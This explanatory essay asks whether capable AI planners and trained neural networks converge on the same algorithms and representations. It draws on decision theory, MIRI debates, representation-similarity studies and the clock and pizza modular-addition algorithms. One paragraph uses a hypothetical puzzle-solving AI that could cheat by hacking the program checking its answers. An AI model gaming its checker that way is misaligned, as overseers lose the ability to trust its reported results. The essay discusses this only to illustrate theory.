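A planner can work forward from its present situation or backward from its goal. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes the second method, backward chaining, as "one particular way of solving the cognitive problems of consequentialism". Suppose a task takes ten steps, each situation has three ways in and three ways out, and only one sequence of steps succeeds. A search from only one end may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. A planner that works five steps from each end and looks for a match examines only 2 × 3⁵ = 486. All of these methods find the same plan given unlimited time, but only the search from both ends is sure to find it if the planner has time for just 1,000 sequences.

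A system can also skip the search and repeat what worked before. A rat that has learned a maze may run the turns that earlier rewards reinforced. Arbital calls such systems "pseudoconsequentialist" because they behave as if they were aiming at an outcome but make no explicit forecast. Habit and planning produce the same behavior as long as the surroundings stay the same. If someone moves a wall, a rat acting on habit runs into it, while a planner with an up-to-date map changes its route at once.

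Habits become impractical when the surroundings vary a lot. If the right response depends on which of 20 possible obstacles are present, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to prepare for. *Without fundamental advances* argues that a system capable of something as novel as curing cancer must therefore work out strategies as it meets each obstacle. More capable systems have less freedom to rely on habits instead of planning, though even a good planner needs some habits, at least to decide which plans to consider first.

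Planners can also differ in how they treat mathematical facts that they haven't proved. About one in 230 numbers with 100 digits is prime, but among those ending in 7 it is about one in 92. Suppose a bet pays 150 to 1 if a particular 100-digit number ending in 7 is prime. A system that considers only the number's length declines the bet, and one that also considers the last digit accepts it. A computer can settle this disagreement by testing the number in a fraction of a second. A disagreement about a cipher that nobody has broken or proved secure would last longer. One system might use the cipher to protect a secret while another waited for a proof.

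Decision theory concerns what counts as the outcome of an action. Suppose a system and an exact copy of it are in separate rooms, each with two buttons. "Keep" pays $1 to the system that presses it, and "share" pays $3 to the other system. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. Neither system's choice affects which button the other presses, so "keep" is always worth $1 more, and both systems end up with $1. Functional decision theory, which MIRI researchers developed, accounts for both copies running the same calculation and getting the same answer. It compares $3 for sharing with $1 for keeping, so both systems share and end up with $3. The two theories can use the same model of the rooms, buttons and payments. They recommend the same action in most everyday situations, where nobody else's behaviour depends on the same calculation.

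A reasoning algorithm also has to allocate limited thinking time. Suppose a program has ten seconds to choose an ambulance's route from a hundred candidates, and needs one second to check each. It could check the ten that look shortest, or ten that overlap as little as possible. Checking the shortest usually finds a faster route. But if all ten cross a bridge that has just closed, the program finds no usable route, while the more varied ten would probably have included one. With a hundred seconds, either method would check every candidate and find the best route.

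Finally, a planner's model of the world may or may not include the planner. Suppose a system has to cool an overheating building by opening the vents and switching off the machines in the basement, including its own computer. If its model leaves out that computer, it may switch off the machines first and shut itself down before opening the vents. The difference appears only when a plan affects the computer running the planner. Ngo thought an AI system might solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness. Yudkowsky answered that training might stumble on self-modelling if self-modelling were even slightly useful.

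Two options for each of these six choices would give up to 64 designs. Some combinations are impossible, since a system that runs purely on habit has no direction of search, but most of the choices have more than two options.

### Two planners on a grid

Suppose two robots, Mapper and Stepper, have to get from the bottom-left square of a five-by-five grid to a charger in the top-right square. They move one square at a time, never diagonally, and have the same map of the blocked squares.

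Mapper works backward from the charger, labelling each open square with the length of the shortest open route. It then keeps moving to the neighbouring square with the lowest label. Stepper moves to the open neighbouring square closest to the charger, counting rows plus columns and ignoring any blocks farther on. Both break ties in the order right, up, left, down.

Each training layout has one blocked square, somewhere in the first four columns but not on the starting square. There are 19 such layouts. In 16 of them the block is above the bottom row, and both robots go four squares right and then four up. In the other three the block is in the bottom row, and both robots move up just before reaching it, continue right to the last column, and then go up. In every layout, each robot makes the same eight moves as the other.

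Now suppose the block is in the middle of the last column. Mapper goes three squares right, three up, one right and one up, and reaches the charger in eight moves. Stepper goes four squares right and one up, which leaves it directly below the block. Its best available move is left. From there, the squares above and to the right are equally close to the charger, so it goes right again and moves back and forth between these two squares forever.

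Both robots predict, rank, search and act, and they share a goal, a map and the concepts of wall and distance. They agreed perfectly on nineteen layouts, so those layouts did not reveal the difference between them.

Looking further ahead makes Stepper disagree with Mapper less often, but it doesn't turn Stepper's algorithm into Mapper's. This is a reply to the objection that Stepper is just a bad planner and that better planners would agree. If Stepper looks two moves ahead, it reaches the charger in ten moves. If it looks three moves ahead, it takes exactly the same route as Mapper. But if the block is one square closer to the charger, their routes differ again, because the dead end is then too long for Stepper to see in time.

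### Building one agent or predicting any agent

The idea that many algorithms are possible has mostly come up in a dispute about MIRI's research on highly reliable agent designs, which seeks a principled theory of reasoning and decision-making. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes two aims for such a theory. Building a safe system requires a theory that covers at least one advanced AI, while predicting whatever AI gets built requires one that covers all of them, including opaque systems trained by other people. If many algorithms are possible, a theory that is enough to build one safe system would help little in predicting others.

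Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim also quote him as writing, "I don't think there's a true rationality out there in the world". These views are compatible, just as an engineer can know how to build a good bridge without believing there is only one good design.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has also doubted that there is one right way to reason. Jessica Taylor's summary of his views, which Rice and Manheim cite, includes the claim that "There are reasons to expect the details of reasoning well to be 'messy'". In an exchange with MIRI researchers, Christiano argued that many decision theories and many sets of starting assumptions are reflectively consistent, meaning that a system using one of them would see no reason to switch after examining it. He took this as a reason to prefer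 "act-based" systems, which defer to people, over systems that pursue a long-term goal on their own. A deferential system could start with a flawed decision theory and let people correct it later.

The game with two buttons suggests that reflection does rule some things out. If a causal reasoner expects someone to copy it tomorrow and make it play, it has a reason to rewrite itself today, because the rewrite would cause both future copies to share and each would get $3 instead of $1. But it has no reason to share with a copy that someone made before the rewrite. So even careful reflection would not make it a functional reasoner in every case.

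*Without fundamental advances* argues that any system capable of hard research will behave approximately like a consequentialist, though such systems can vary internally. It predicts that the internal workings of trained systems will be "a mess", like those of humans.

Wentworth is more hopeful about prediction. Rice and Manheim report that he is working toward a theory that could predict arbitrary agents, and that he compares it to statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles. One could in principle calculate everything about a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice we need statistical mechanics to make useful predictions. A theory of agents might similarly leave out the details in which algorithms differ, and so predict what agents do without necessarily explaining how they think.

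### The case for a simple common core

Ngo asked Yudkowsky why powerful general reasoners should be "more common than other types of agents which score highly on our loss functions", the measures that training tries to minimize. Yudkowsky replied that hard problems contain many subproblems, which are easier to solve with a few overlapping patterns than separately. He said that many kinds of search will find those patterns first, and that the patterns then work on new problems too. As a comparison, he said that nobody could train a system to drive red cars very well without also bringing it close to driving blue ones.

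His main evidence is human history. Evolution never selected people for designing cars or proving theorems, yet brains that evolved for making handaxes and dealing with other people can do both. In their second dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why human abilities carry over to new environments, and Yudkowsky wrote, "The human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple." Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the related argument that a basic understanding of counterfactual reasoning would help people understand the first generally intelligent AI systems.

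Human history shows that at least one general algorithm exists and that evolution could find it. But all humans share one ancestry, so they are a single example, which can't show that every other general reasoner works the same way. Narrow tasks suggest more variety. Ngo observes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AI systems met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with much less generality than people had expected. Yudkowsky allowed that a shallow system with a huge memory and a deep search might prove a famous conjecture without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

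Whether a common core would limit the choice of algorithm also depends on what the core is. Yudkowsky asks people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts, but he considers it dangerous for the same reason as a powerful planner. In his words, "What's consequentialist isn't the system that does the work" but the work itself. If that is the core, all effective planners share it in the way that Ana and Dan share multiplication, and they can still use different algorithms. His claim that the coherence in the brain is simple goes further, because it concerns the mechanism. Ngo suspected that real systems would be messy enough to limit how well any such abstraction applied to them. Yudkowsky answered that good abstractions still apply to a messy world, "just with some messiness around them".

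### What coherence and selection theorems constrain

Coherence theorems might seem to supply the missing argument about mechanism. Suppose Omar prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay $1 to swap a fruit for one he prefers. A trader can give him a cherry for his apple, then a banana for the cherry, then an apple for the banana, which leaves Omar with an apple again and $3 poorer.

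In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a system's choices between gambles meet four conditions, the system acts as if it gave each outcome x a number u(x), the outcome's utility. It always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x), where p(x) is the probability of x. One of the four conditions forbids circles like Omar's.

The words "as if" matter because systems can make the same choices through different calculations. Suppose someone offers two systems a 60% chance of $100 for $50, and both care only about expected money. One multiplies 0.6 by 100 and compares the result, 60, with the price. The other divides the price by the prize and compares the result, 0.5, with 0.6. They agree about every offer of this kind. A third system could look up the same answers in a table and be equally coherent. Yudkowsky told Ngo that agents can avoid losses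 like Omar's only by weighing possible futures in their minds, but the theorem does not imply this, since the system with the table can avoid such losses without weighing futures.

In a complicated world, though, a table of answers grows too large to store, just as a set of habits does. A capable system therefore has to calculate because its memory is limited, not because it is coherent, and we still can't infer from its coherence which calculation it uses.

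A system's choices don't even determine its beliefs and preferences. *Without fundamental advances* gives the example of an AI system that solves puzzles and could cheat by hacking the program that checks its answers. Training might make it averse to cheating, or might give it the false belief that cheating doesn't work. Suppose hacking is worth the effort only if the expected benefit is more than 5. One system values a successful hack at 100 but thinks it has a 1% chance of working. Another values it at 2 and thinks the chance is 50%. Both calculate an expected benefit of 1, so both behave honestly. If they learn that the hack is certain to work, the first system will cheat and the second still won't.

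Wentworth's programme of "selection theorems" looks for results about the kinds of agents that evolution, training or a market would favour. A standard result about betting shows how this can work. Suppose many gamblers repeatedly bet on heads at even odds, using a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and each always stakes a fixed fraction f of their money. The long-run growth rate per bet is

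0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f),

which is highest at f = 0.2. A gambler who stakes 20% typically gains about 2% per bet, while one who stakes half loses about 3%. After enough bets, nearly all the money will belong to gamblers who stake about 20%. Some of them may have solved the equation, and others may have copied a neighbour.

Selection of this kind acts on behaviour, so it doesn't determine which algorithm produces that behaviour unless running the algorithm uses up resources. If solving the equation cost a little money each time, gamblers who bet by fixed habit would end up with more, at least until the coin changed. Wentworth also hopes for theorems about internal structure, which would need to account for this use of resources. Training a neural network creates similar pressures, which may favour one algorithm over another that performs equally well.

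### Momentum or fitness

Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for an assumption that he thought lay behind much of this dispute. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes him describing it as a mindset in which "reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". In everyday mechanics, any object's momentum is its mass times its velocity. Evolutionary fitness has no such formula because it depends on an organism's whole body and its surroundings, so an oak and a beetle can both be very fit for almost entirely different reasons. Ngo was sceptical of realism at the time but has since moved close to it.

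If good reasoning is like fitness, we should expect many different algorithms. But there could also be many if good reasoning has an exact theory. Multiplication has an exact theory, and people still multiply in different ways. Similarly, many algorithms could meet a single correct standard for good reasoning. To predict a system's algorithm from theory alone, we would need realism about rationality to be true, and a reason why only one algorithm meets the standard with a reasonable amount of computation.

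### Whether near-optimal planners become alike

A weak chess program may have recognizable habits, such as trying to control the centre of the board. An Arbital article argues that as a program becomes far better than people, the fact that it plays whatever will win overrides any description of its style. A reader of the article asked whether an expert could tell apart two superhuman programs, one that attacks like the former world champion Mikhail Tal and one that defends like Tigran Petrosian, even if neither ever lost to a human.

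Near-optimal players must choose the same move when only one is best, but they can keep their own styles when several are equally good. An empty five-by-five grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, and Mapper and Stepper took the same one only because they broke ties in the same way.

Two systems that choose the same moves may use different algorithms. A perfect player of noughts and crosses could search through every continuation or follow a short list of rules. Better play makes the algorithm harder to infer, because a near-optimal system rarely makes the mistakes that would reveal its algorithm. An observer could still learn something by timing its moves, seeing the hardest problems it attempts, or looking inside it, as researchers have done with small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

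Getting closer to the optimum helps only if the systems agree on what is optimal. In the discussion *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Jeremy Gillen claims that a highly capable system will have long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, because it would abandon goals that vary with context if it reflected on them. mattmacdermott finds the argument shaky. If Gillen is wrong, two very capable planners could rank outcomes the same way in one setting and differently in another.

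Decision theory presents the same difficulty even when the goals are identical. More thinking time would resolve the disagreement about the ambulance's route, and Stepper would take Mapper's route to the charger if it looked far enough ahead. But if the two-button game came without warning, a causal reasoner with unlimited time would still press "keep", and a functional reasoner would still press "share".

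## Whether separately trained networks form the same representations

Mapper and Stepper had the same map by assumption. Real systems have to learn their own concepts, and researchers can compare neural networks to check how similar those concepts are. Each layer of a network represents a photograph as a list of numbers, often several hundred, with one for each unit in the layer.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared the individual neurons of several separately trained networks. They tried matching each neuron with one neuron in another network, predicting it from a few neurons there, and matching groups of neurons with other groups. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), the image classifiers reliably learned the same edge detectors in their early layers, but their more meaningful features sometimes differed. *Agent Embeddings* applied the method to small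 networks that balance a pole. The skilled networks had more similar representations than the poor ones, even though the skilled networks moved differently.

### Two measures of similarity

Comparing single neurons can miss concepts that two networks share. The two factor models of pupils' test scores had no factor in common, yet both placed the same pupils close together. Most later studies therefore treat a network's representation of each input as a point in space and compare how two networks arrange these points.

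Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall geometry. For each network, subtract the average representation from every representation, then make a table K of the inner products between inputs: for each pair, multiply their matching numbers and add up the results. Then

CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √(Σ K_A(i, j)² × Σ K_B(i, j)²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs i and j. CKA lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 when the two tables are proportional.

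The mutual nearest neighbours measure is more local. For each input, it compares the k closest inputs in one network with the k closest in the other. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs.

These measures can disagree almost completely. Suppose each network represents each photograph as a single number. CKA is then the squared correlation between the two networks' numbers.

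| Photograph | Position in network A | Position in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 10 | 20 |
| Truck | 11 | 21 |
| Oak | 20 | 10 |
| Pine | 21 | 11 |

With k = 1, the neighbour score is a perfect 1, because every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks. But CKA is only 0.25, because the vehicles and the trees have changed places.

Suppose network C puts a cat at 0, a tiger at 1, a dog at 3 and a wolf at 4, then a car at 100, a bicycle at 101, a motorboat at 103 and a canoe at 104. Network D is the same except that the tiger swaps places with the dog, and the bicycle with the motorboat. CKA is 0.999, but the neighbour score is 0. Network C groups cats with cats and land vehicles with land vehicles, while D groups tame animals together and vehicles with engines together. Two networks can therefore have a nearly perfect CKA and still differ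 on every concept finer than "animal" and "vehicle".

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that neither score changes if we rotate a network's whole arrangement or enlarge it evenly, but both can change if we stretch it in one direction. Stretching loses no information, so two networks with a low CKA may still hold identical information in different formats. A CKA of 1 means that they store these inputs in the same format, apart from rotation and size. A high neighbour score shows only that some information is shared. Neither score tests whether the networks use the same algorithms, since they could arrange their inputs identically and then reason about them differently.

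A measure that also ignored stretching would often be useless. If two networks have at least as many units as there are test inputs, some linear map will usually turn one set of representations into the other exactly, however unrelated they are. Yao and colleagues conclude that we must specify which differences count before we can judge whether networks are converging.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

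*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data, objectives and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and better networks recover more of the one world that produced both.

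Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by checking whether they placed the same photographs of places close together. Models that could do more of a standard set of visual tasks had representations more similar to one another than weaker models did. They used the same method to compare models trained only on images with models trained only on text, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more nearest neighbours it shared with the vision models.

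"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained networks might form the same representations. First, each extra training task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that work for every task. Second, larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to be able to form the best representation. Third, deep networks tend to learn simple solutions, and this tendency gets stronger as they grow, which further limits the representations they are likely to form.

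They also describe an idealized learner for which convergence would follow from the data. Some networks learn by pulling together the representations of things that occur together and pushing apart those that don't. With no limit on size, and a fixed setting for how sharply it separates them, such a network would give items x and y an inner product of

log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] + a constant.

If surfboards and beaches occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the inner product of their representations is log 4 above the constant. Any two such learners with the same statistics would have the same geometry. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that this explains real networks. Different data sets may have different statistics, and the table for billions of items may not fit into a few thousand dimensions.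 It is also unclear how the result applies to ordinary language models.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the senses limit convergence. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its colour. A caption likewise leaves out most of a picture. Imperfect agreement between text and image models is therefore consistent even with the unique hypothesis, provided each model has learned part of the same full summary.

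### Does agreement really grow with size?

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons, unrelated to shared concepts, why larger networks might get higher similarity scores.

One factor that can inflate similarity scores is width, the number of values in a representation. In a space with many dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart, so any two random arrangements look alike. On 1,024 inputs, two sets of random noise would have a CKA of about 0.16 with 192 values per input and about 0.89 with 8,192. Chance agreement on the ten nearest neighbours is only about 1% at either width.

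Depth can also raise the similarity score by chance, because Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reported the best match. Networks with 12 and 24 layers give 288 pairs to compare, and doubling both depths gives 1,152.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs so that images no longer went with their captions. They repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers, for many shuffles and found the level c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If the original score s is at least c, the calibrated score is (s − c)/(1 − c); otherwise it is 0.

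They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared overall geometry.

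In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in October that the calibration itself can remove a global trend. Suppose a small pair of networks scores 0.30 where chance gives 0.10, and a large pair scores 0.40 where chance gives 0.30. The original score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.14. This correction would be fair if the score and the chance level came from the same layers. But the chance level for the best match depends mostly on the layers that vary in the most independent directions, which may not be the layers that match best.

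Shi and colleagues measured how closely CKA with vision models followed size in four families of language models:

| Language models | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. This favours their explanation, but one result went against it. They had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would also keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the best pair, but it reversed. They also had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to establish a trend.

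Global convergence therefore remains an open question. The neighbour trend is more robust, but it also depends on seemingly minor choices. For example, Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before comparing networks. Without clipping, the trend at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models reversed on both measures, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbours.

### Links, distances and the size of the test

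A month before Shi and colleagues replied, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the comparison of local and global measures had mixed up two questions. The nearest-neighbour score depends on which items are linked, while CKA depends on how far apart the items are. To get a global measure of links alone, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. After calibration, the share of tree links that two networks had in common grew with model size, much as the neighbour score did.

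You et al. then weighted each shared link by how closely its lengths in the two networks agreed. The weight was exp(−|log(d_A/d_B)|/τ), where d_A and d_B are the link's rescaled lengths in the two networks, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. A link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour scores fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of their original values, and the tree scores fell by similar amounts. The scores also grew less with model size as the test got stricter. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

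The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest link between the item and the rest. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would produce, but this overlap had no established trend with model size.

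Even the agreement about neighbours is modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that it collapsed on much larger collections unless the number of neighbours grew with the collection. Shi and colleagues saw the same effect when comparing ten neighbours for each image. Vision and language models typically shared 9.1% of these neighbours in a collection of 256 images, but only 0.85% in one of 16,384, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve images.

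This is partly because the test gets harder. Among 256 images, the ten nearest to a photograph of a spaniel might include any dog, while among 16,384 they might all be spaniels on grass. Chance agreement also falls, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so relative to chance, the models' agreement rose from about twice the expected level to about fourteen times. Their representations clearly have information in common, but they match far more closely on broad categories than on fine ones. That fits a limited stock of useful concepts better than a single complete set that every capable network has already learned.

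### Matching individual features

Bangachev and colleagues looked for shared concepts more directly. They assume that a network represents a thing as a weighted sum of its attributes, so "cat" might combine "animal", "furry" and "pet". If two networks use the same attributes but weight them differently, things that share many attributes will be close together in both, but the exact distances will differ. This would explain why networks' representations match better in which things are neighbours than in their geometry.

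Like Kirchner, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract the attributes, training them on 30 sets of representations from vision, language and combined models. Two networks usually shared more neighbours when compared by these features than by their original representations, especially if one network worked with images and the other with text. The researchers also paired the features of two networks one to one, and the match was thousands of standard deviations better than for shuffled data. This rules out coincidence, but it does not show that most features have a close counterpart, because with so much data even a weak match would be highly significant.

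Some of the remaining disagreement seems to come from a lack of data. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, so a word four times as common had about half the shortfall. Random error in an average shrinks with sample size in the same way.

More data would not remove every difference, however. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Doubling one of those numbers and halving its weight in the reconstruction leaves the output unchanged. After ordinary training, no two runs agreed closely on the distances between encoded inputs or on which inputs were neighbours, even with unlimited data. With a penalty on large weights, they agreed reliably once they had about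 4,000 examples. With that many examples, the runs kept the same information under every training method, so any remaining differences were in how they encoded it.

### Translation without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a translator called vec2vec that converts one network's representations into another's, which a similarity score cannot do. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. They gave two such models a million passages each, with no passage in common, so vec2vec had to learn from the two sets of numbers alone, without seeing how both models represented the same passage.

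The translator maps both kinds of embedding into a common space and back. Training rewards it when a second network can't distinguish its translations from real embeddings, when translating an embedding there and back recovers the original, and when the relations between passages stay the same. If each model's embeddings formed a perfectly round cloud, every rotation would fit equally well, as in factor analysis, and the translator could not find the right one. The method can work only if the two clouds have similar irregular shapes.

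Jha and colleagues tested their translation method on new passages in batches of 8,192. When they translated from a model called Granite to one called GTR, the correct embedding was the closest to the translation 99% of the time. Without translation, its average rank was about 4,169, no better than chance. These two models were built on different base networks, RoBERTa and T5. Some of the other successes are weaker evidence, because three of the models share the base network BERT and their embeddings already matched at least 99% of the time without translation.

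The translators were trained on search questions and Wikipedia answers, and most also worked well on tweets. On medical records, accuracy fell to 60% when translating from Granite to GTR and to 1% when translating from GTR to another model, E5. So the shared structure, or at least the translators' mapping of it, was much less reliable on unfamiliar material.

This is the best evidence that separate networks have much of the same information. It doesn't show that their representations are isomorphic, because picking the right passage out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits, and an embedding of several hundred numbers can hold far more. The formats differ, but a fairly small network can convert between them, whereas recovering the prime factors of a large product can be very hard. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns embeddings with linear transformations. Jha and colleagues claim this kind of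 convergence only for networks with the same training objective and the same type of data.

### Shared data and shared design

Separately trained networks might form similar representations because humans produced their training data. People choose to photograph dogs and beaches and to write captions about them. A language model and a vision model could therefore both learn the concept of a dog even if that concept were peculiar to humans. The argument from how quickly children learn words had the same weakness.

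Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that similarity between networks does not establish what either represents. Activity that correlates with dogs also correlates with the patterns of light that dogs reflect, so two networks could be perfectly similar even if both tracked the light rather than the dogs. They think the evidence fits a weaker claim, that networks trained on large data sets "develop similar useful structures". This is close to Maxwell's useful hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that text and image models align, but objects that reality is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

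Similarity of design also affects how well networks agree. When Shi and colleagues enlarged their collection from 256 to 16,384 images, language models that differed only in their random starting point kept about 96% of their neighbour agreement. Pairs of vision models kept about 42%, and pairs of a vision and a language model about 9%. In another experiment, they trained small image networks on the same kind of pictures with two different objectives, and all 64 pairs failed the test for agreement about neighbours. Although the networks were small, this result counts against the idea that the data alone determine which concepts a network forms. The language models in the calibration dispute were not large either. The biggest in Shi and colleagues' size trends had about 30 billion parameters, while the largest current models have more than a trillion.

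Language models can also be compared with brains, which have a very different design. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans of people reading, listening or watching. Most fitted a linear map from the model's activity to the brain's and measured how well it predicted new scans. Several found that larger models predicted better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained models of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Similarities between models and brains could also come from human data, because people wrote the text that the models learned from.

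A better test would use networks that learned from something other than human descriptions. Shi and colleagues cite two studies of networks that learn from physics calculations to predict the energy of arrangements of atoms. Edamadaka and colleagues found that two of these networks, Orb-v3 and MACE, agreed strongly about which whole structures were similar. Li and Walsh compared individual atoms within crystals and found almost no overlap between an atom's nearest neighbours in Orb-v3's representations and those in MACE's. Human descriptions can't explain the agreement about whole structures, but both networks were still learning to predict the same physical quantities.

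## Whether networks that solve the same problem use the same algorithm

Similarity scores can't show whether two networks share an algorithm, so researchers reverse-engineer networks small enough to understand almost completely. The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12.

### Two ways to add on a dial

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that one such network adds using a method now known as the clock algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can use a second method, which they named the pizza algorithm.

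Both methods start by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour dial, the number a is at an angle of 30a degrees, with coordinates (cos 30a°, sin 30a°). So 9 is at 270°, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, or (−0.87, 0.5).

The clock algorithm adds the angles. 270° + 150° is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network has coordinates and not angles, so it combines the two rotations by multiplying:

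cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 9 and 5 this gives (0.5, 0.87), which is where 2 sits.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), halfway from the centre of the dial to the 7. The pairs 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 8 and 6 also add up to 2, and all of these midpoints lie on the line between the 1 and the 7. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on.

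The network can do this by doubling the midpoint's direction. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies at 210°, which doubles to 420°, the same direction as 60°. A midpoint at the other end of the same line, at 30°, also doubles to 60°. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values. For a midpoint (x, y), it can calculate |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 9 and 5, these are 0.18 and 0.35, the coordinates of a point at about 63°. The nearest number is 2, at 60°. Real networks use a more complicated version of this calculation.

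The midpoint method fails for 9 + 3. These numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial, where all the lines cross. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, 4 and 10, 5 and 11, and 6 and 12 have the same midpoint, but all six pairs have different sums. The clock algorithm still works for 9 + 3, since 270° + 90° is a full turn, which gives 12.

Each algorithm gives every candidate answer c a score, and the network picks the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

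clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 when the two numbers are equal, 0.5 for 9 and 5, and 0 for 9 and 3.

Zhong and colleagues' networks added numbers on a dial of 59. No two numbers on this dial are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause mistakes. The networks compensate by using several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. A pizza network got 33% of the sums right when the researchers left it only one of its circles, and 91% when they left it three. A clock network with three circles got them all right.

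Some pizza circles also have a companion circle on which every angle is doubled. On a 12-hour dial, doubling puts both 9 and 3 at 180°, and the opposite point, 0°, is 12, the correct answer. It puts both 2 and 8 at 120°, and the opposite point, 300°, is 10. But the companions had little effect on the final answers in the network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely.

### What tips a network from one to the other

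The clock algorithm has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. In a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, the attention mechanism makes this possible because it weights each input by an amount that depends on the inputs. The pizza algorithm needs only sums and absolute values, which the network's other layers compute easily.

Zhong and colleagues added a setting they call the attention rate. At a rate of 1 the network has ordinary attention, and at 0 it gives every input the same fixed weight. All of the networks solved the task perfectly, but those with a low rate mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with a high rate mostly learned the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the clock, probably because their other layers were more powerful.

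Two tests told the algorithms apart. The first compares how an answer's score changes when the position of each input shifts slightly. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two positions, so shifting either one should have the same effect. The two effects were 99% similar in a typical pizza network and 33% similar in a typical clock network. The second test measures how much the network's confidence in the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. On a scale where 0 means that distance explains all the variation in confidence, the pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85.

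Many networks fit neither description. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. A few networks seemed to use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

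### One algorithm behind both?

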